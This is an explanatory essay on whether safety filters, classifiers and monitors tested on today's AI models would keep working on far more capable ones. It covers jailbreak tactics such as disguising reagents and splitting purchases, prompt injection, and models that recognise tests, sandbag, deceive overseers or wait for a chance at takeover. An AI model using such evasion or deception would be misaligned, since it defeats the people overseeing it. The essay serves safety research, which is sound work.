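# Whether safety filtering that works on today's AI systems would carry over to far more capable ones

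## What safety filtering is, and what it would mean for it to carry over

Safety filtering means screening what goes into or comes out of an AI model, and removing, blocking or flagging whatever the developer judges dangerous. Developers can filter the text a model learns from, users' requests, the model's answers, the reasoning it writes down before answering, and the actions it takes when it operates software by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, filter at several of these points and test their filters on their current models. Far more capable models are likely to follow, and filtering "carries over" to them if it keeps working, or if today's tests remain good evidence of safety. Whether it does depends a good deal on the filter and on which of several claims about it is meant.

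### Where a filter can sit

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns most of its general knowledge. In fine-tuning, they then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it better at reading X-rays or to teach it to refuse certain requests.

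Suppose someone wants to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products and asks for help from an AI assistant that can also shop online.

Data filtering happens before pretraining. A program called a classifier scores each piece of training text for how likely it is to be dangerous, and the developer removes the passages about making such gases. The finished model never learns what those passages say, though it may still know a fair amount of chemistry.

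An input-output classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that monitors a finished model. It reads the request and the answer, scores the exchange, and cuts it off if the score is too high. The assistant may still know how to make a toxic gas, but the user doesn't see the instructions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic explain why the classifier should see the request and answer together. Attackers had told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made its answer look harmless without the request.

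A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. There it might find a plan to split the shopping between several stores so that none of them notices. Or it can watch the model's actions and see the orders themselves, whatever the reasoning contained. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, covers both reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so an order may go through before the system flags it. It also looks for harmful behavior that no user asked for, such as an agent making destructive changes to someone's data.

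Developers use these methods in layers. For agents run inside the company, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five successive layers: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and a human response. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal numerical states instead of its text.

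### How to tell whether a filter works

A classifier that gives scores needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an item. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 dangerous ones, and a classifier flags 500 exchanges, 90 of them dangerous. Its recall, the share of dangerous items it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are dangerous, is 18%, and the other 410 flags are false alarms. A lower threshold would catch some of the ten dangerous exchanges it missed, but it would also produce more false alarms. Their number can rise fast because harmless exchanges far outnumber dangerous ones.

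The figure of 500 in a million is realistic, though the others are invented. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. To compare classifiers, they often adjust each one's threshold until it refuses 0.1% of a standard collection of chat conversations, then measure how many attacks get through. Their final system uses two thresholds. A probe that needs little computation checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. A false alarm by the probe uses a little extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low.

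When a data filter removes harmless text by mistake, the model loses knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe a tradeoff between efficiency, precision and recall. They cite a filter that used less than 1% as much computation as the training run but discarded many harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, varied their filter's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of the training text. Stricter settings removed the target subject more thoroughly but also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

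Researchers often measure a data filter's effect on a model by looking at the model's loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss at a single point is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth. Lower loss means better prediction, so a successful data filter leaves a model with high loss on text about the removed subject and low loss on other text.

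Loss falls as models grow. Model size is the number of parameters, and training computation is the total arithmetic done in training, which rises roughly with model size multiplied by the amount of text. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, points out that size alone is an ambiguous measure of capability, because developers who want to use their computation efficiently increase the text along with the parameters. Researchers therefore often express a data filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more training computation a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the removed subject.

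### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who expects filtering to carry over may mean that the same filter will work unchanged on a stronger model. They may mean that developers can use the same method to build a new filter that works on the stronger model. Or they may mean that test results from the weaker model are still good evidence about the stronger one.

The input-output classifier is the best candidate for reuse unchanged, because it works on text, and instructions for making a gas read much the same whichever model wrote them. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this when they compared a classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 with an older system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. They judged that the difference between the two models mattered little, since earlier work had found the classifier's own robustness to be the main factor. But they also report that some attackers got past the older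 system by scattering a request through a long context and having the answer come back in disguise, which made the task harder for the model as well as the classifier. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A stronger model might lose much less accuracy, while an unchanged classifier would be as easy to fool as before.

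A probe cannot carry over unchanged, because its settings fit the internal states of one model and a successor's internal states are different. Anthropic has to train a new probe for each new model, so for this kind of filter the only question is whether the method of training probes would carry over.

A filtering method may depend on something that is unavailable when the model being trained is more capable. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data of models with at most 1.8 billion parameters. To train the classifier that identified medical text, they used labels from much more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4. They note that such a gap between the labelling model and the trained model becomes harder to find as the trained model grows. For the most capable model in the world, there is no stronger model to provide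 the labels. They would have to come from an equal or weaker model, which would make the method different from the one that did well in most of their experiments.

Test results can fail to carry over even when the recipe works, as happened in Rathi and Radford's experiments. They trained models from 61 million parameters upward, and their filter worked at every size as measured by loss. They also compared the models on medical exam questions, but the smaller models did so badly, even when they had read all the medical text, that the comparison didn't show whether filtering helped. At 1.8 billion parameters, the exams did separate the filtered models from the unfiltered ones, and the filtered models scored close to guessing. A developer with only small models and exams would have seen no benefit and might have dropped a recipe that works. The opposite mistake seems more worrying for safety.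 A developer might credit the filter when a small filtered model fails an exam, although the model may have failed only because it is small.

Tests on small models can also favor the wrong filter for larger ones. The clearest cases come from quality filtering, in which developers keep the best-written or most useful text without considering whether it is dangerous. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a body of text. Keeping 3% gave the best accuracy when training computation was small, but progressively lighter filtering did better as computation grew. A developer could have avoided the error by searching for the best setting again at the larger scale instead of copying it from the small models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when text was limited and computation was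 very large, using no quality filter eventually worked best. Safety filters are meant to make a model worse at something, so neither result transfers directly to them. Casper and colleagues leave open a related question about safety, which is whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from fewer examples.

Tests of a filter can carry over to a much larger model even when the filter itself does not. If the filter's recall drops steadily from one model size to the next, and the drop continues on that model, the developer could have predicted the decline from the earlier tests.

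### Why nobody can simply test it

The direct test would be to run the filter on the much more capable model, which does not exist yet. Waiting for that model has drawbacks, especially for data filtering, because the developer has to choose the filter before pretraining starts. Casper and colleagues warn that a failure may only show at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it may require retraining from scratch. With a monitor, the first real test on a stronger agent also gives that agent its first chance to get past the monitor.

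Even when researchers have the model to test, testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this evaluation awareness together with external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test that produced it. Canale distinguishes observed alignment, the result of the evaluation in use, from true alignment, which nobody observes directly. In his toy model, the observed score stays at 100% while the true one falls, because failures that the evaluation misses keep accumulating. Researchers also cannot rely on inspecting the model's workings instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the research that attempts this and describe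 a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They expect the gap may widen as models grow.

That leaves indirect evidence. Argument is the easiest kind to produce and can cover the most capable systems, because it doesn't require a model to test. One can argue, for example, that a sufficiently capable model would work out a removed fact from the chemistry left in its training text. This shows what would have to be true for a filter to fail, but not how capable a model would have to be, or whether the filter would fail at all.

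Experiments across model sizes show a trend, which then has to be extrapolated to larger models. Canale shows one way this can go wrong. He treats the effort needed to hold a given risk at a fixed level as a power of model size, N^α. If the safety budget rises in proportion to model size, effort outgrows it only if α is above 1. But the exponent can change with size. If total effort is 100·N^0.5 + N^1.5, for example, the first term dominates at N = 1, and effort grows with an exponent of about 0.51. The exponent rises to 1 at N = 100, where the two terms are equal, and to about 1.49 at N = 10,000. Canale proves that when effort is a sum of power laws like these, a fit on small models underestimates the exponent for large ones. Real filters may not follow such sums. His review of published trends gives a more practical reason for caution, as most of the comparisons he found cover only two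 to five model sizes within one family, and the direction of the trend differs from risk to risk.

Other experiments deliberately create the gap in ability by using a weaker model in place of the human overseer and a stronger one in place of the future system. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count how often the stronger model fools the overseer. Canale summarizes one such study as finding that oversight succeeds less often as the gap grows. These experiments cannot test a model that is more capable than the people running them, and a small model may be a poor substitute for a person.

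Records of successive deployed models come closest to real conditions, because they cover real users and determined attackers. They can also include unfavorable results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It is hard to read a trend from these records, because developers seldom change one thing at a time. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared differed in their classifiers, in the questions testers had to extract answers to, and in the bounties paid for success.

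## Arguments that success on weaker systems does not carry over

Even accurate test results from today's filters may be poor evidence about far more capable models. The best-known arguments for this view come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in the book that building superhuman AI would by default end with people losing control of it. They write mainly about alignment, which means giving a model the goals its developers intend, so their arguments fit some filters better than others.

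### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer sends 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and the filter stops every one. If the filter's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

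Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials that recorded no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that this result does not show a drug to be harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

An attack success rate of 0.1% may still be too high. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes almost 300,000 tests without a failure. The largest of the eight public test collections in that review has 2,100 items.

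The tests also have to be independent. Developers often write many variants of one prompt, and a filter that stops one variant will probably stop the others. If the variants come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, then under the correction Kaur describes, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

The most important condition here is that the tests come from the same distribution as real use, meaning that each kind of case is equally common in both. Kaur shows why with an extreme example, in which a filter fails only on cases that almost never appear in the tests but make up nearly all of real use. The filter will probably pass every test and then fail nearly every time it is used. Without some assumption that links the tests to real use, a clean test record puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

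Developers can correct for a difference between tests and real use if they know what it is and it has a limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving more weight to tasks that are more common in use than in the tests. If no task is more than B times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most B times the test rate, and the 3/n bound becomes 3B/n. With B = 10, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 1%. But if real use includes cases that the tests could never include, B has no limit and this method can't bound the failure rate.

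The correction also assumes that the AI system in use is the one that was tested. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if failure rates can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials then carry no information about future ones. Four of the five arguments below challenge the assumption that the system is the same, while the one about dangers that people do not understand challenges the count of failures.

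### New abilities can bring new failures

The simplest argument is that more capable models can do things that weaker ones cannot, and some of these new abilities create new ways for a safety measure to fail. Tests on weaker models could not have exposed those failures, so success in those tests does not show that the measure will work on a stronger model. For example, a monitor that checks each of a shopping agent's orders separately would pass every test on a model too weak to think of splitting a dangerous purchase between stores.

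Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that success on weaker systems does not carry over to far more capable ones, and *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* makes a similar prediction for each new phase of capability. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* offers a historical parallel. Earlier steam-powered devices, such as pumps, had never needed brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes and allegedly crashed it into a wall.

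Yudkowsky also guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will appear only after models start deliberately looking safer than they are. This assumes that such deception, which he expects, appears about as early as the typical problem. He presents the estimate as a guess from ignorance, and it has little weight as evidence.

The best short reply, from a comment on the steam engine essay, is that a new failure could appear at any step in a gradual process, but that doesn't make one likely at every step, especially if the last few steps brought none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a change in conditions does not by itself mean safeguards will fail, and that some may remain adequate. A bigger change also does not always mean a greater risk of catastrophe.

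Li and colleagues developed a way to put an upper limit on the chance that a system's next run will fail in a way that no earlier run did. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed about 3,000 sessions, on average, to establish that this chance was below 10%. This is useful for deciding when to stop testing one system, but the guarantee does not extend to a more capable successor.

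In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a model's abilities start to extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He argues that many different tasks reward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, so training keeps pushing a model toward them, while nothing comparable pushes its goals toward the ones its developers intended. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but didn't make that their goal, and they went on to invent condoms. If he is right, the model would become more capable and also begin to work against its filters.

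Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, questioned the comparison with evolution in a December 2025 talk. Developers can test how models behave in new situations, which evolution never did with early humans. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment extends further than capability. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision the AI would have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

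The 3/n bound applies only to the system that was tested, and a stronger model is a different system even if users send it the same requests. Developers can establish the bound again by testing the stronger model once it exists, and extending protection one model generation at a time may limit how much changes between tests. They can also try to produce the stronger model's problems early, in a weaker model. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they foresee every serious problem, manage to produce it, and find a solution that still works on the stronger model.

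### The first failure that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument still applies if safety measures are tested again on the stronger model, because they think failing such a test eventually becomes too dangerous. Above some level of capability, an AI system could do irreversible harm if it tried, for instance by killing everyone. Below that level, people survive failures of their safety measures and can learn from them. The measures must therefore work in the first truly dangerous case before anyone has tested them in one.

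The book calls the two periods Before and After. A supplement to the book, reproduced in the online discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, gives the analogy of deciding whether a coworker named Bob can be trusted as dictator of a country. He might first be made mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, and he would never have the option of sending the army to intimidate parliament. A model with no realistic chance of taking over is in a similar position, so its good behavior is weak evidence about what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they could not test. They think this takes a solid understanding of what is being built, which AI researchers do not have.

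Part of this argument is true by definition. The first system able to do irreversible harm cannot be one of the systems whose failures were all survivable. The tests never include the case that matters, so B has no limit and the record gives no bound. This does not mean that the measures are likely to fail. One participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that an argument this abstract cannot show that AI is an exception.

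In reply, Carlsmith accepts that there will probably be a first moment when an AI could kill people, though he thinks good control of its options might prevent one. But he objects that the book conflates giving a model new options with making it more capable. Developers who have tested a model thoroughly know something about it when they give it new options. He wants them to keep a model's first real opportunity for takeover from coinciding with a large jump in its ability, but concedes that they may not be able to if capability rises very fast.

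Another participant in the online discussion doubted that dangerous tendencies would stay hidden until the critical moment. Models already do real work with growing independence, so this participant expected to see larger and larger failures long before any model could take over. Others replied that developers can fix every failure they see and still not know whether their improved monitor would catch a model with a real chance of success, because such a chance is very hard to fake in a test. A capable model might also realize that acting early would give it away. Expecting early warnings seems reasonable for careless or inept models, but less so for a model that deliberately waits, the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

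The argument is also much stronger for monitors meant to stop an agent from taking over than for input-output classifiers. Developers can test a classifier on a model that knows how to make a chemical weapon and survive repeated failures, because nobody has to make the weapon when testers get the instructions past the filter. A fully realistic test of a monitor would have to give the agent a real chance to take over.

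### Danger that a filter's makers do not understand

Even when developers can safely test a model and read everything it produces, they still have to recognize which outputs are dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that a much more capable model will find plans that people would not have thought of, with effects that depend on parts of the world people understand poorly. If a filter's makers can only teach it to recognize dangers they can identify, it will miss some of the dangerous plans.

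He gives the example of people in the thirteenth century, who could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design depends on physics they didn't know. He adds that if people can fully understand a plan's effects before an AI carries it out, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field.

This affects the 3/n bound even if the tests perfectly resemble real use, because n tests with no recognized failures may still include unrecognized ones. If the people grading the tests notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a bound of 1%, not 0.1%. Li and colleagues' method can correct for an unreliable grader, such as another AI model, but only if every real failure has some chance of getting a correct label. The method cannot make this correction when nobody can supply that label.

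One reply is that a filter can often work without understanding a plan. It can block every order for certain chemicals, whatever the reason, or every attempt by a model to copy itself to another computer. Carlsmith suggests a similar rule for the model itself, under which it would reject certain kinds of action without calculating their consequences. He notes that a model pursuing a long-term goal can look for the nearest action that the rule does not cover, so developers have to cover enough of the alternatives. He is not convinced that this is very hard.

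A filter could block everything it cannot recognize as safe, but it would then block many of the new ideas people wanted a more capable model for. A participant in the online discussion of the book noted that overseers will also have their own AI help. Whether that is enough depends on how well a trusted but weaker model can judge a stronger one.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when people know what to filter for, such as instructions for making a known nerve agent. It is stronger for an invention nobody has seen, or for a long series of actions that each look harmless.

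### Models that recognize their tests

A model can also pass a test because it knows that it is being tested. If it can tell tests from real use and has some reason to behave better in tests, its good results do not show that it is safe elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that a model with strategic awareness can choose its visible behavior to deceive its overseers, including about how capable it is. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* applies this point to safety tests, arguing that they are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably distinguish them from real deployment.

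This breaks the 3/n bound, and running more tests cannot repair it, because the model can recognize tests and behaves differently in them than in real use. There is already some evidence that models notice tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in one model to 20.6% in experimental ones, and that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior.

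For filters, the effect depends on what developers are measuring. There is no evident reason for an input-output classifier to work better during a test. But a model that deliberately fails a chemistry exam looks the same as one whose training data contained no dangerous chemistry, so developers could wrongly conclude that a data filter worked. Kaur recommends running the same test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, to find out how often the test reveals it. This comparison would still mislead developers if the reference model showed its ability and the new model hid it.

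The most practical reply is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI tested a method that uses past user traffic to simulate a new model's release. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, and the researchers made their predictions for one of them, GPT-5.4, without knowing the outcome. The simulations gave informative estimates of how often the models misbehaved after release. The rate of evaluation awareness in the simulations was also much closer to the rate in real traffic than the rate in traditional tests was.

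This is good evidence that realistic testing can predict ordinary misbehavior. It is weaker evidence about rare or unprecedented situations, because past traffic contains few or none of them. If a model can check whether it really has an opportunity to do serious harm, it may recognize a simulated conversation as a test even when the conversation is realistic in every other respect. Carlsmith agrees that deliberate deception by a model undermines attempts to learn from tests how it will behave in new situations. He concludes that developers have to rule out such deception by some other method first.

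### Knowledge that a model can work out again

The last argument is specific to data filtering. A sufficiently capable model can work out some dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge, so removing dangerous passages from its training text will stop being enough at some level of ability. People invented explosives without having read about them. Yudkowsky argues more generally that the methods an AI learns for solving wanted problems also work on unwanted ones. He compares trying to separate the two to trying to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

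The reply is that reasoning cannot replace missing information. Picking one recipe out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information, because each bit halves the possibilities on average. Yudkowsky accepts that such limits exist but thinks they are very high. If the text left after filtering contains no evidence about which recipe works, a model cannot find out by thinking harder. It would need an experiment, a web search or help from a user, and the developer could filter those too.

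The remaining text may contain a great deal of the missing information about a weapon that follows from standard chemistry, and much less about a procedure whose details people discovered by trial and error. Experiments on recovering removed knowledge can measure this for particular models. The 3/n bound again does not carry over, because the system has changed. If a weak model fails all 3,000 questions on a removed subject, that result gives no bound for a stronger model that could work out the answers.

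### Which premises evidence can settle

Lawfare's review objected that the book's central thesis depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, and perhaps cannot: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. These questions cannot be settled by definition, although two narrower claims can: tests cannot expose a failure that requires an ability the tested model lacks, and the first irreversible failure cannot have had a survivable trial run.

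Researchers can test much of the rest. They can measure how often a gain in ability defeats an existing filter, how much removed knowledge comes back as models grow, and how a model's behavior in tests compares with its behavior in real use. They can also measure how often weaker overseers miss danger in a stronger model's work, but not for dangers that nobody yet understands. How a model would behave with its first real chance to do irreversible harm is also an empirical question, but a direct answer could come too late to be useful.

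The two sides also disagree about how to count the evidence so far. Soares responds to the charge that his view is unfalsifiable. He says in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him, but that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds. He expects little new warning evidence, so he admits that people who are skeptical now may stay skeptical until it is too late, and he calls this inconvenient.

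Carlsmith objects that some people treat every alignment failure as evidence for their pessimism but don't count the successes as evidence against it. If current training gave models thoroughly alien goals, he would expect capable models to have started reasoning that they should take over because they want a different world than people do. By December 2025 he had seen some scheming of other kinds, but not this reasoning. He counted its absence as evidence against the pessimists and said he would revise his view if models began to reason this way.

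## Arguments that protection can be extended one model generation at a time

If developers can replace their filters many times before a far more capable model exists, today's filters do not have to work on that model. Each new model would be only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers would test their filters on it, fix what failed, and use the new model to help build filters for its successor. Today's test results would have to hold only as far as the next generation, when developers would run new tests.

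For an input-output classifier, extending protection one generation at a time would mean retraining it on the attacks that testers find against each new model. A data filter could use labels from the current model, so the labeller would be only one generation behind the model in training. An older model, which developers already know well, could monitor a newer one.

### A chain of successors

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets out this argument most directly. Its author thinks an AI takeover is plausible but sees no good reason to think it nearly certain. In the first of two scenarios, developers train AI agents to about human level on closely supervised tasks, and the agents keep following instructions when given much more freedom. Developers then assign them the remaining safety problems, perhaps running the equivalent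 of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed. The agents build a slightly more capable successor that is still trustworthy, and that successor does the same, so no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself.

The second scenario requires less of the first agents, which need to be reliable only on research tasks that would take a person about 12 months. Developers ask them to build a system that is reliable on 24-month tasks, which works if building that system is a 12-month task. The author suggests two ways for the weaker agents to check the stronger one. Many of them can share the grading of one long project, or they can set problems whose answers they know and the stronger agent doesn't, such as forecasts of past events. Developers can similarly check a monitor by planting a known act of sabotage among an agent's actions and seeing whether the monitor finds it.

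A skeptic might object that many small changes add up to one extreme change, so the chain only hides the problem. The author disagrees, arguing that the labor spent on oversight grows in step with capability, because more capable models do more of the checking even as their work becomes harder for people to check.

Carlsmith favors using AI labor to help make the next generation of models safe, a use he stresses in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). But he describes his earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), as a breakdown of the problems that an adequate approach must overcome, not as a solution. The most central problem, in his view, is that nobody can safely and directly test whether a model will turn down a real chance to take control. The earlier essay therefore explains how a growing supply of oversight labor could help, but it doesn't show that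 this will be enough.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before the first critical try at alignment. He accepts that alignment has to work on that try, but thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nothing can be learned beforehand. He expects that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting flaws in the grading, in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy works. He was less confident about models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. In late 2022 he put the chance that researchers could study that problem equally well in advance, if it arises at all, at more than one half.

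Christiano also suggests looking for safety methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. An input-output classifier for known dangers does fairly well by this standard. A monitor does worse if its good record depends on agents not yet trying to evade it. Christiano sees a similar danger in training with human graders, which could suppress bad behavior in models up to human level and then fail in more capable ones.

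Yudkowsky says that finding a solution is impossibly hard even with the help of experiments on weak systems, and he wants humanity to stop and augment human intelligence first. He does not call the experiments worthless, so his main disagreement with Christiano is about how much researchers can learn from them.

### The continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The plan does not assume that capabilities will grow smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems automate AI research, capabilities could jump within months and the assumption could still hold, because research effort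 would have jumped too.

Continuity lets developers test their approach repeatedly and find mistaken beliefs as capabilities grow. It also lets them prepare for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. The plan covers systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. It therefore offers a reason to think developers can address superintelligence later, and doesn't treat today's tests as evidence about it.

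The approach of Shah and colleagues can tolerate some sudden gains in ability, but a model must not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in a single jump. Sudden gains must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each must be confined to a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do. A single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. A fundamentally different way of building AI would also force them to reconsider the whole approach.

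In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with several of the plan's other assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". A great deal depends on it, even if it is probably true.

### How large the steps have been

Broad test scores have mostly risen smoothly. Shah and colleagues cite one study whose predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in training computation. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. GPT-3 made such a jump on arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a task chosen to trip up language models.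 Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computation, so tests on models of intermediate size might have shown the change coming.

Bengio and colleagues report another measure, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2026. At that rate, a developer who released a model every six months would multiply task length by about 1.8 with each release and by about 380 over ten releases. Going step by step is attractive because each round of testing has to cover less than a doubling in task length. If the doubling time fell to three months, each round would have to cover a fourfold increase.

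Dangerous abilities may not improve at the average pace. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society groups in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They noted that new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The increase partly reflects how hard people were looking, but it is far larger than the typical step in task length.

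A filter can also fail suddenly even when the abilities that defeat it improve smoothly. Suppose an agent needs 20 consecutive actions to get around a monitor, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, the whole attempt succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A developer who measured only completed attempts would see almost no successes for several generations and then a steep rise.

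Measuring the separate actions would give earlier warning, but only if the developer knew which actions mattered. Similarly, Shah and colleagues present evidence that many apparent jumps vanish under a better measure, but they concede that researchers may identify that measure only after seeing the jump.

### Whether testing keeps up

Small steps help only if developers learn something reliable at each one. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Claude Opus 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. In such a case, the developer has taken the next step without the information that was supposed to justify it.

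Developers may also start to depend on a model, including for safety checks, before outsiders can examine it. According to the Singapore participants, companies first use their most capable models internally, for work such as developing new models and automating safety evaluation.

A model's abilities can change after testing, too. Shah and colleagues warn that someone outside the developer could discover a new way of prompting a model or connecting it to tools that makes it much more capable, giving users abilities that no safety test had covered. Users often discover abilities that the developer missed, but the developer can then update a classifier or monitor. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall them. If the data filtering for such a model proves inadequate, the developer can fix only the next release.

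In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of these attacks fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. They describe a similar contest between developers and attackers over jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. To train a model against a failure, developers need specific examples of it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

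A commenter on the 2025 post compared the approach to computer security, where engineers patch old holes while new features create others. If the comparison holds, repeated repair may keep the danger tolerable without bringing it near zero. That could be enough for scams or ordinary hacking, but not for irreversible failures.

If AI progress speeds up sharply, people may not have time to run each round of tests themselves. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work of AI safety, and that risk will be higher during the transition. Testing can then keep pace only if the AI systems that do it are capable and trustworthy.

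### Overseers that improve along with the models they watch

Christiano has described a design in which the overseer improves automatically. One part of a model, the planner, proposes plans, and another part, the overseer, answers questions about them. Training rewards the planner for plans that people, helped by AI, judge to be good, and the overseer for accurate answers. Both parts learn from the same data and share most of their internal workings. Christiano asks what would stop the overseer from learning to recognize a plan to disempower people if the planner learned to devise one.

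This is a strong reply to the objection that a fixed filter would face an ever more capable model. But Christiano's own research concerns the case in which it fails, where the planner uses something it has learned about the world that the supervisor's answers omit. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture also argued that a deployed model can keep notes and use outside tools, so some of its reasoning may happen where methods for inspecting the model do not reach.

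Extra oversight labor also helps less when the overseers share blind spots, which is especially likely if they are copies of a single model. If each of five overseers independently missed one dangerous plan in five, all five would miss only about one in 3,000. But if one dangerous plan in 20 depended on something that none of them understood, they would miss at least one in 20, however many copies the developer ran.

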